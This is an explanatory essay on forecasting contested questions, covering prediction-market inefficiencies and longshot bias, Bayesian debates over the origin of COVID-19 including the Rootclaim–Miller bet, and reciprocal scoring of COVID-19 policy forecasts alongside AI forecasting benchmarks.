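Clinton replied that accuracy was not really the paper's subject. His main finding is that the exchanges priced the same contract differently and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1. If they add up to 97 cents, anyone can buy both and collect a sure dollar, so in an efficient market such gaps should vanish quickly. Instead, these arbitrage opportunities peaked in the last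 two weeks. On 58% of Polymarket's national presidential contracts, a rise one day tended to reverse the next, which suggests that traders were overreacting, often to one another.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Traders can't profit from a gap smaller than the fees, so counting the days when prices didn't add up overstates how inefficient the markets were. DL News also treats it as an anomaly that "Dem wins by 6% to 7%" and "GOP wins by 6% to 7%" sometimes rose or fell together, but both should rise when news makes a very close result less likely. The disagreement between exchanges is harder to dismiss. A chatbot that quoted "the market" in October 2024 could have given Trump a 53% or 60% chance, depending on the exchange.

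### Longshots and partisan traders

Bettors have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it on Kalshi, where people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The error is small in percentage points. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price, read as a probability, is only two percentage points too high.

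The size of the bias in political contracts is uncertain. Bürgi and colleagues found a less clear bias there than in most categories. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found it in political contracts on Polymarket. However, their result across all subjects depends on how they group the bets. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% overall but gained 4.1% when every event counted equally.

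Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a much larger distortion in the middle of the range, where political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50 cents. Le's estimate implies correcting a Kalshi price from about a week before the outcome by raising the odds to the power of 1.83. A price of 70 cents, which means odds of 7 to 3 (2.33), would become odds of about 4.7, or a probability of 83%. By this estimate, the prices were not "almost perfectly accurate", at least in politics. But Kalshi could list election contracts only from October 2024, and many contracts on one election win or lose together. A chatbot that converted every 70-cent price to 83% would therefore be relying heavily on a few elections.

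Critics in 2024 suspected that the young men who bet on elections were buying the candidate they liked. Crane and Strumpf tested this with trading records that Kalshi supplied. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. But the money came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris. Among those with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the side a trader took was unrelated to the politics of their home area.

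A trader's home area is a crude measure of their politics, since a Trump supporter in a Democratic city counts as mostly Democratic. PredictIt's 2016 records are better because they include party registration. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36% on him. PredictIt's $850 limit may explain why party loyalty mattered more there, because it kept profit-seeking traders from betting enough to outweigh everyone else.

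### The 2026 midterms

Kalshi's election trading grew from $1.3 billion in the 2024 presidential cycle to over $2.5 billion in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A few people still supplied most of the money. In August, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1% of accounts held 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket.

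Traders correctly expected the Democrats to win both the House and the Senate. The markets got some races wrong, including a Democratic victory in South Carolina. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate, but the figure means little without a definition of accuracy, because most congressional seats are safe. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a more useful comparison from the New York Times, which found that for most of the race the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets did better near Election Day, when the forecasts and polls were out of date.

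In August a candidate in Wisconsin lost after Kalshi's traders had put the chance of victory at 95%. One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%", according to Fortune (2026). That is correct, because a single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. For the same reason, the markets don't deserve most of the credit they received for 2024.

The federal government has mostly sided with the exchanges. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration has sued states that tried to ban the exchanges under gambling laws, and that the head of the CFTC has called their bets "exciting products". Senators from both parties have challenged the CFTC's authority over such contracts.

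Critics worry most about manipulation. After a fake poll circulated last summer, Amanda Fischer of the reform group Better Markets told Michigan Public that prediction markets "are very easily manipulated" (*What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026). The political scientist Andy Hall imagines one candidate's price suddenly rising in October 2028. In his scenario, CNN, now Kalshi's partner, reports the rise around the clock while nobody can tell who is buying. Hall thinks manipulation is difficult, though easier where little money is at stake, and that it might not change votes.

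### Quoting the price

For an election with an active market, a chatbot would usually do better to quote the price than to estimate the probability itself. Dominus compared AI forecasters with the market prices and crowd estimates available to them on ForecastBench. The benchmark's organizers ran their own models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, the models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index, little better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

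Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. That count is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. An entry that simply copied the prompt's price would also have fallen short. Compared with the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably improving on it.

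Quoting a market price also has a political advantage. A Democrat and a Republican who asked a chatbot on the same day would get the same number, and neither could dismiss it as the chatbot's opinion. But if millions of people saw market prices through chatbots, a manipulator would have more to gain by moving those prices. Hall urges news organizations to consider how much money is behind a price, and a chatbot could do the same by stating that amount with the exchange and the date.

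Most disputed claims have no market price to quote. Traders prefer bets that are entertaining or profitable, and sports and cryptocurrency account for about 62% of the money on Polymarket. More fundamentally, an exchange can only pay out on questions that resolve. It can list a contract on next year's unemployment rate, and even make the bet conditional on a rise in the minimum wage, but it cannot pay out on how many jobs the rise itself destroyed, because that question never resolves.

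An exchange could also sell a contract that pays $1 if US intelligence agencies declare by 2030 that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory. Its price would be a forecast of a government announcement, so it could jump after an election even if no one had learned anything new about the virus.

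## Bayesian estimates of where COVID-19 came from

No tournament or market can settle where COVID-19 came from, so anyone who wants a probability has to work it out from the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives a procedure. You begin with prior odds, which are the odds you would give before seeing the evidence. For each piece of evidence you estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Then you multiply:

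$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \cdots$$

If you consider a laboratory leak and a natural origin equally likely, and then learn something three times as probable under a leak, your odds become 3 to 1 in favor of a leak, or 75%. Five such clues give odds of 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

The 99.6% is right only if the clues are independent. Each clue's ratio should be how much more probable that clue is under a leak than under a natural origin, given the clues already counted. If the five clues amount to two independent ones, the probability of a leak falls to 90% (odds of 9 to 1), and the chance of a natural origin rises from 1 in 244 to 1 in 10. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* illustrates this with a deck of cards. Someone who finds mostly hearts and spades in the top half can't count the clubs and diamonds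 in the bottom half as a second coincidence.

Many clues about COVID-19 overlap in this way. If doctors looked hardest for patients around one market, that would affect both the count of early cases there and the map of where patients lived. The Wuhan laboratory's expertise in coronaviruses also overlaps with its plans for risky experiments, since a laboratory without that expertise would be unlikely to have made such plans.

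### A $100,000 challenge

Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal, has tried since 2016 to apply this arithmetic to hard public questions, using a method he calls Rootclaim. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes its estimate of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. The calculation starts from the 14.32% rate among Russian men in their sixties. It lowers the estimate for a healthy lifestyle and a full head of hair and raises it sixfold for a swollen face, among other adjustments, and ends at an 86% chance that he does not have cancer.

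Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any Rootclaim conclusion. Both sides wait for the answer if it will eventually be known; otherwise, they debate before judges they both accept, whose verdict settles the bet. Rootclaim had concluded that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and Peter Miller, an unknown programmer and mountaineer who had studied the question for years, took the bet.

The money was a large part of Miller's savings. He thought a fair-minded judge was about 80% likely to side with him, so if the two judges' votes were independent, the chance of both going against him was 20% squared, or 4%. But both judges would hear the same arguments from Miller, who was nervous, so his risk was probably higher.

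The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of the three sessions, each side argued for an hour and a half, and then both answered questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf in the session on genetics. Alexander, who wrote the fullest account of the debate, received $1,000 for holding the stakes.

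### What the two sides argued

Miller's best evidence came from the Huanan Seafood Market. The first five confirmed cases had links to it, as did about half of the first 40. Vendors in one corner sold live wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. The laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, is about six miles away. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in the city, and that the chance of its surfacing at the market was about 1 in 10,000, the share of residents who worked there.

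Wilf answered that the virus had been spreading unnoticed until an infected person brought it to the market, a crowded, badly ventilated building. He said doctors then found cases there because they were looking there. He pointed to other Chinese outbreaks that began in seafood markets with no wild animals, such as one in Beijing. Miller blamed those outbreaks on imported frozen fish, and said that doctors started looking for market links only on December 30, after many of the early patients had fallen ill. He also argued that the virus could not have been spreading for long, because cases doubled about every three and a half days and an outbreak that began a month earlier would have been about 256 times as large by January.

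Both sides found support in the genetics of the early virus. Early samples fall into two lineages, A and B, which differ by two mutations. A is closer to the known bat viruses, but all the cases found at the market were B. Deigin concluded that the virus had spread elsewhere as A before it reached the market. Miller replied that B was twice as common and more varied, so it probably started spreading in people first. He added that two infected animals could have brought the two lineages to the market a few days apart. A swab from the market did contain lineage A, and the first known A patients lived nearby.

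The argument over whether the virus was engineered centered on its furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps it infect human airways. No other known virus in its immediate family has one, and the site seems to have arrived as a single insertion of 12 genetic letters. In a 2018 proposal called DEFUSE, the Wuhan institute and American colleagues had asked for funding to collect bat coronaviruses and add such sites to them. Deigin thought the proposal came close to describing how the virus was made.

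Miller replied that the funder rejected the proposal, that the proposal assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina, and that the institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to SARS-CoV-2 to start from. He added that the site is unusual and virologists of the time would have expected it to work poorly, whereas insertions of this size occur fairly often in nature. Deigin thought the institute could easily have had a suitable virus it had not yet published.

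Miller had no good explanation for why a natural outbreak would start in Wuhan. Wilf estimated that only about 1.5% of natural outbreaks of this kind would start there, and Miller could argue for perhaps 10% because the city is a trading hub. Few laboratories elsewhere in the world did as much work on coronaviruses as Wuhan's.

### The verdict and the numbers

Both judges decided in favor of Miller. The judges and debaters each produced a Bayesian calculation, as did Alexander and Daniel Filan, who had watched the debate. Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), quotes a reader's list of the results, which work out as follows.

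| Person | Odds | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a leak | 99.8% |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 against | 6% |
| Filan | 25 to 1 against | 4% |
| van Treuren | 320 to 1 against | 0.3% |
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 against | 0.08% |
| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 against | practically 0 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude. Even the four people with no side in the debate differ by a factor of about 80. That hardly matters when they all favour a natural origin, but a factor of 16 in the odds is enough to turn an 80% chance of a leak into a 20% chance.

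A few inputs account for most of the gap between the debaters and the judges. The figures below are approximate because the four divided up the evidence differently. Wilf's figures come from a version of his estimate that allows less for error, and they multiply out to odds of about 11 million to 1.

| Input | Wilf | van Treuren | Stansifer | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the institute leaks such a virus | 1 in 83 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 380 million |
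| Chance that a leak would first show up at the market | 10% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ratio for the furin site (leak : natural) | 363 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 20 : 1 | 1 : 235 |
| Ratio for the failure to find an infected animal | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Much of the first row depends on whether the institute secretly had a close relative of the virus. Wilf put the probability of that at 50%, van Treuren at 1% and Miller at 0.1%. Wilf's figure for the market is 250 times van Treuren's and 1,000 times Stansifer's. The two debaters disagree about which hypothesis the furin site evidence favours.

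The judges put little trust in their own calculations. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence and added a calculation mainly out of fairness, because he had criticized Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren thought that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the inputs, where it is harder to see. Alexander's first calculation gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin because of errors. He had planned to ignore the result and keep his estimate of about 90%.

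### Extreme numbers

Wilf complains that he had reduced his ratios to allow for his own mistakes and Miller had not. He says he could have put the chance of the furin site evolving naturally at one in a million, but used 1 in 20. Wilf (2024) writes in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, they ended up with "some average of the two", and that this favoured whoever had offered the more extreme figures.

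The reasoning behind his caution is sound. A DNA test may have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a random innocent person, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that, so a match is much weaker evidence than a billion to one. The same applies to Miller's 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is wrong and that markets are places where outbreaks tend to surface, with a 10% chance for this one. Then the probability that a leak would first show up at the market is

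$$0.99\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}+0.01\times\frac{1}{10}\approx\frac{1}{900}$$

A 1% doubt about the argument has reduced its strength by about nine tenths. Such an error occurred in a much-cited genetic study, which put the odds that the virus had jumped to humans twice at 99 to 1. The odds fell to 6 to 1 after someone found a mistake in the study's code.

Alexander accepts the principle but points out that it has no obvious limit. Anyone can think of a hundred reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who refuses to be more than 99% confident in ruling out each one would put the chance of a sunrise at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alexander cut his own ratio for the market from 10,000 to 500, partly as a blind adjustment for how strongly Wilf disagreed.

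Both judges deny having based the verdict on the calculations, which also answers the complaint about it. Wilf was the first to mention an enormous figure during the debate, when he cited odds of 700 million to one in favour of a leak to show where the evidence would lead without any correction for human error. Miller then showed a slide that multiplied some twenty steps into odds of about 10²⁵ to one against a leak. Alexander at first presented the slide as a serious mistake, but later apologized after concluding that Miller had meant it entirely as a joke at Rootclaim's expense.

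Treating related pieces of evidence as independent can exaggerate their combined weight. Miller put the chance that a scientist would choose one odd feature of the furin site at 1 in 10, and another at 1 in 20, which makes 1 in 200 if the choices are unrelated. But a scientist who makes one unusual choice may well be testing unusual sites in general, which would make the second choice likely. Miller has conceded that he may have counted the laboratory's secrecy several times.

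Wilf's corrections for error are just as hard to check, and they affect his answer more than any single piece of evidence about the virus. Evidence that produced odds of 700 million to one in the debate produced 500 to one in the published comparison, and Rootclaim's stated conclusion is 94%, or about 16 to one.

Alexander suggested that Rootclaim train five people in its method and see whether they independently reach similar answers. I think this is the best available test for a question that never resolves. Agreement wouldn't prove the five right, since they could share a mistake, but answers that differed by a factor of a thousand would show that the method is too unreliable to justify stating a percentage. Wilf doubted that the test would convince a wide audience.

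### Levin's analysis and Gelman's doubts

In January 2025 the economist Andrew Levin published *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, which reached the opposite conclusion from the judges. It compares a natural virus from a wild animal with a leak of a "chimera", a virus that scientists have modified. Levin starts from even odds and multiplies four likelihood ratios, which statisticians also call Bayes factors:

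- 2.3 for the outbreak starting in China
- 20 for its starting in Wuhan, given that it started in China
- 27 for the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market
- 12 for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors

The product is about 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak, which Levin calls overwhelming evidence. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against a leak would still end at 149 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.3%.

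The first ratio shows how much judgment goes into such inputs. To estimate where a leak would happen, Levin counted each country's recent papers on bat coronaviruses and divided by its income per head, as a stand-in for laboratory safety. This gives China 43.6% of the world's risk. The method is crude, since it gives Madagascar 5.6% on the basis of a single paper, but Levin's range for China is about 30% to 56%, so the crudeness has little effect on a ratio of 2.3.

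Levin differs from the judges mainly in his last two ratios. He conditions each on the outbreak being in Wuhan but apparently not on the other, although the same doctors found both groups of patients, so he may have counted some evidence twice. Different interpretations of the market can explain the disagreement, but double counting can't, because the odds of a leak would be over 1,200 to 1 even without the 12. Stansifer thought a natural outbreak in Wuhan had a 20% chance of starting at the market and a leak had a 0.01% chance of surfacing there, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 in favor of a natural origin. Combining that ratio with Levin's even starting odds and first two ratios gives a leak a probability of about 2% instead of 99.99%.

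A colleague asked the statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote a standard textbook on Bayesian methods, whether a sensible person should find Levin's analysis convincing. Gelman replied in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, "I don't know." He thinks the likelihoods are a bigger problem than the prior odds, for two reasons. First, someone has to choose which facts count as data. Second, "lab leak" is a composite hypothesis, made up of different stories that make different evidence probable. A worker might have caught an unmodified virus while collecting samples, in which case the furin site is no clue, or the institute might have built the virus. The probability of the evidence under "lab leak" is an average over these stories, weighted by how plausible each is, and nobody has good weights.

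Gelman says that the biology intimidated him and that he had not studied the analyses closely, so he is questioning the approach rather than showing that Levin is wrong. The comments below his post illustrate the first problem. The physicist Michael Weissman, who has published his own Bayesian case for a leak, describes a pattern of sites where laboratory enzymes could cut the virus's genome. He says the pattern occurs in about 1 in 600 natural coronaviruses, but he thought it too shaky to use until drafts of the DEFUSE proposal came out with plans that resembled it. Another commenter replies that the same sites appear in bat viruses. The odds can change a hundredfold depending on whether an analyst counts the pattern as data, and from what point.

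### Forecasters, experts and governments

People who weighed the evidence without multiplying likelihood ratios have mostly given less extreme answers. Alexander reports that Good Judgment's superforecasters, who studied the question in depth, put 75% on a natural origin and 25% on a leak. They were practised at avoiding overconfidence but were not experts in virology. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries, who also favoured a natural origin. The survey should be treated with some caution, because *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning* notes that a substantial fraction of respondents claimed to know a study that the organizers had made up.

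US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. By 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and not the odds, so these judgments show which origin each agency considers more likely, but readers can't convert them into percentages.

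The World Health Organization has become less certain. Its joint mission with China called a leak "extremely unlikely" in 2021, which Levin translates as odds of about 100 to 1 or more against. Its advisory group on new pathogens could not reach a conclusion in 2022. In its June 2025 report, the group found that most of the available evidence supported a spillover from animals. It could not investigate or exclude a leak, however, because China had not supplied the information the group requested.

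Politicians have been more definite. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact, without a probability. One argument in it is that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. The strength of that argument depends on how well people searched. Chinese authorities had the market's animals killed without testing any raccoon dogs, and scientists still haven't found the animal reservoir of Ebola after more than 40 years. If investigators would probably have found no infected animal even if the origin was natural, then the lack of one is weak evidence against a natural origin, and the judges' ratio of 1 to 1 is more accurate than Wilf's 4 to 1.

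Experts still disagreed in 2026. In an August draft, Weissman (2026) contends that the virus was already fairly widespread before the first known market case, and cites an earlier paper by some of the market theory's leading proponents. The virologist Angela Rasmussen takes the opposite view in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, where she calls the evidence incompatible with every leak hypothesis so far. Also in August, Welborn (2026) reported in *Biden COVID Czar Finally Admits Virus Came From Chinese Lab* that Ashish Jha, who coordinated Joe Biden's COVID-19 response, now thinks a leak is likely. His change of mind should shift a probability estimate only as far as the evidence behind it justifies.

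### An answer a model could give

A model asked for a probability could use four deliberately rough inputs, each covering a whole group of related clues.

Levin lists eight pandemics between 1900 and 2018, all from animals. A common rule for such records is to add one imaginary case of each origin, animal and laboratory, which gives the next pandemic a 1 in 10 chance of coming from a laboratory, or odds of 1 to 9. If Wuhan would be the site of 30% of the world's leaks of this kind and 3% of its natural outbreaks, the location favours a leak by 10 to 1. The market evidence favours a natural origin, and a ratio of 10 to 1 allows generously for missed cases and mistaken arguments. The furin site and the DEFUSE plans together might favour a leak by 3 to 1.

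$$\frac{1}{9}\times 10\times\frac{1}{10}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}$$

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. This matches the superforecasters' figure, but the match confirms nothing, since anyone can pick round inputs that lead to a number they already know. The calculation is more useful for finding what the answer depends on. If the market evidence favours a natural origin by only 3 to 1, the probability of a leak is 53%. If it does so by 30 to 1, the probability is 10%. The model's answer could then read:

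> COVID-19 probably came from an animal through the wildlife trade. The chance of a laboratory accident is about 25%, and reasonable readings of the evidence range from about 10% to 50%. People disagree mainly about how much the early cases at the Huanan market prove.

Many readers won't like it. In a poll that Alexander cites, 66% of Americans believed in a leak and 16% in a natural origin.

New evidence would change the estimate by the same arithmetic. Finding a stored sample from an infected market animal would lower the probability of a leak to below 2%, if such a find were 20 times as probable under a natural origin as under a leak. Proof that the Wuhan institute had a very close relative of the virus in 2019 would raise it to 91%, if that proof were 30 times as probable under a leak. If doctors confirmed a separate, earlier cluster of cases elsewhere in the city, the market evidence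 would no longer favor a natural origin, and the probability of a leak would be about 77%.

Some relevant records may still come out. Taibbi (2026) reports in *The Covid Cover-Up Suffers a Blow in Court* that a federal judge gave the Defense Intelligence Agency until September 7 to produce its documents on the virus's origin or formally withhold them. If a government or a former official makes a new statement without new data, the estimate should stay at about 25%.

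## Forecasting what COVID-19 policies would do

In August 2020 Americans were arguing about whether the federal government should make everyone wear masks in public. Nothing will ever show how many people would have died that year under a federal mandate, because the government never imposed one. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a way to get careful forecasts of such effects by paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts.

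### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Karger and colleagues warn against measuring a mandate's effect as the gap between two conditional forecasts, one of deaths if there is a mandate and one of deaths if there isn't. Their reason is that governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Suppose that a severe winter and a mild one are equally likely, and that a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either.

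| | Severe winter | Mild winter |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 270,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 80% | 20% |

If the government imposes a mandate, the winter is 80% likely to be severe, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 270,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 234,000 deaths. If it doesn't, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 300,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 140,000. The mandate saves 20,000 lives on average, but comparing the two forecasts makes it look as if it causes 94,000 deaths.

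Language models give answers like this too. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI disaster costing over $1 billion would be if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced models. The answer was 62% with the law and 8% without it. The reasoning given was that such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and that if it did pass, some shock had probably forced it through. This is a sensible conditional forecast, but a legislator who took the difference between the two probabilities as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law causes disasters.

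One fix is to condition on the other causes as well. In the table, comparing severe winters only with other severe winters gives 270,000 deaths against 300,000, which is the correct effect. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables would make 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through, but an AI system could do it at a higher cost. The fix works only if the variables include everything that affects both the policy and the outcome.

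Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people would die if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed as it is now, so forecasters don't have to wonder what made the government act. FutureSearch similarly tells its model to imagine advising someone who is about to decide. The company sells these forecasts, and its evidence that the instruction works is that the model's reasoning looks right, rather than a measured record on causal questions.

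### How reciprocal scoring works

A better question still doesn't resolve, so the Brier score can't reward good answers to it. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts:

1. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records and split them into separate teams.
2. Each forecaster estimates deaths without the policy and deaths with it.
3. The organizers find each team's median.
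4. They pay each forecaster according to how close their estimates came to the other team's median. The penalty grows with the square of the gap.

The argument for honesty is that your best guess at the other team's median is whatever you think the evidence supports. You can't contact its members, but you know that they are good forecasters who will study the evidence, and they know the same about you. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the Schelling point here, which is economists' term for an answer that people settle on without communicating.

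Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they would win just as much by all saying zero without doing any research. Saying zero is no longer a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number.

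Shared bias is harder to remove. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. If she believes the true value is *T* and expects the others to say *M*, her best report is

$$f = \frac{\alpha T + \pi M}{\alpha + \pi}$$

The model assumes that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so *T* and *M* are the same and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks the others overstate the lives saved by 10,000, and the two weights are equal, she will report 5,000 more than she believes. A bigger prize will push that excess closer to 10,000. If she has the same bias as the others, the scoring doesn't correct it, so two teams of lockdown supporters could agree perfectly on an exaggerated benefit, or two teams of opponents on an exaggerated failure.

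Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have proved well calibrated, so it isn't worthwhile to assume they are biased. That record comes from questions whose answers became known, and few of those questions would have revealed a political bias.

Rewarding agreement also discourages people from using what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of two players who win if they label a picture identically. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx". Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. For the 12-person teams they used, it is 28%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

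### What the two studies found

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, India's COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Central Park. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first competed for prizes for accuracy, the second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery whose outcome didn't depend on accuracy.

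The participants competing on accuracy and those trying to match the panel did about equally well. Their median scores were −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the lottery group, on a scale where lower is better and zero is the lottery group's average error. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast and not just its midpoint, the participants trying to match the panel did slightly worse than those competing on accuracy (*p* = 0.03), but still better than the lottery group.

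Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, not one another. The superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, and participants may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match respected experts as to match the facts, but it didn't test what happens when each group is trying only to predict the other's answers, as the method requires for policy effects.

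The second study did have two teams try to predict each other's estimates. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, the teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters, estimated US deaths under 11 policies and two bundles of policies. Some of their combined estimates for 2020 follow.

| Policy | Median forecast of deaths | Median estimate of lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 285,000 | – |
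| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 236,188 | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 261,100 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 255,000 | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 266,800 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 266,700 | 8,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 270,000 | 0 |

The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected the bundle to save fewer lives than the total its three parts would save separately, which makes sense because masks matter less when people stay at home.

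The group's forecasts of total deaths were one part of the exercise that could be checked, and they were too low. The United States reported just under 379,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, well above the group's median forecast. For 2021, the forecasters gave a median of about 110,000 and a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. These errors don't prove that the estimated policy effects were wrong, but if the mandate's benefit is proportional to the number of deaths, the estimate of 20,750 lives saved should have been about 27,600.

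The estimates also depend on how you summarize them. The median forecasts with and without the vaccine prize differ by 15,000 deaths, yet the median forecaster thought the prize would save nobody. The tournament also didn't produce a distribution of effect sizes. Forecasters gave one range for deaths without a mandate and another for deaths with one, but most of the width of both ranges comes from uncertainty about the epidemic. Subtracting one range from the other therefore doesn't give the probability that the mandate would save 5,000 lives or 50,000.

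In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven of the 19 gave as a reason that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and of bans on only the larger gatherings. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked first among single policies, although studies define those orders differently. Astral Codex Ten argues that even a perfect match with the best scientific paper wouldn't be very impressive, because forecasters could have found and copied that paper.

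Reciprocal scoring can therefore show that a probability for a policy's effect matches what careful people expect other careful people to say. That is better evidence than one pundit's guess, but it can't rule out an error they all share.

Researchers have also used people's skill at predicting others' forecasts to decide whose forecasts to trust. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in a tournament on existential risks, the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. The best predictors may have understood the arguments better, but the measure may also partly reward having typical opinions, since someone who has them can predict others well just by assuming they agree.

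### Replaying a simulated world

Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models from about late 2025 did worse on conditional questions, seemingly because they didn't quite understand the concept. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

To score causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing, and play both versions to see what difference it made. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a small pilot in which the researchers gave one civilization a new form of government or 500 extra gold. All nine models forecast the altered game's outcome more accurately, on average, when they were told about the change.

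A larger study of the same name, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from the same point to see how often any event would happen. They asked 24 models for probabilities, revealed one fact about the game's future, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models usually adjusted their probabilities in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Their new forecasts were no better on average than their old ones. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games.

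The models did better at forecasting the effects of a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. The models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, so these results may understate what they can do. Because the conditional and causal questions came from different simulators, the study can't show whether a model confuses the two kinds of question, as a reader might with the 62% and 8%.

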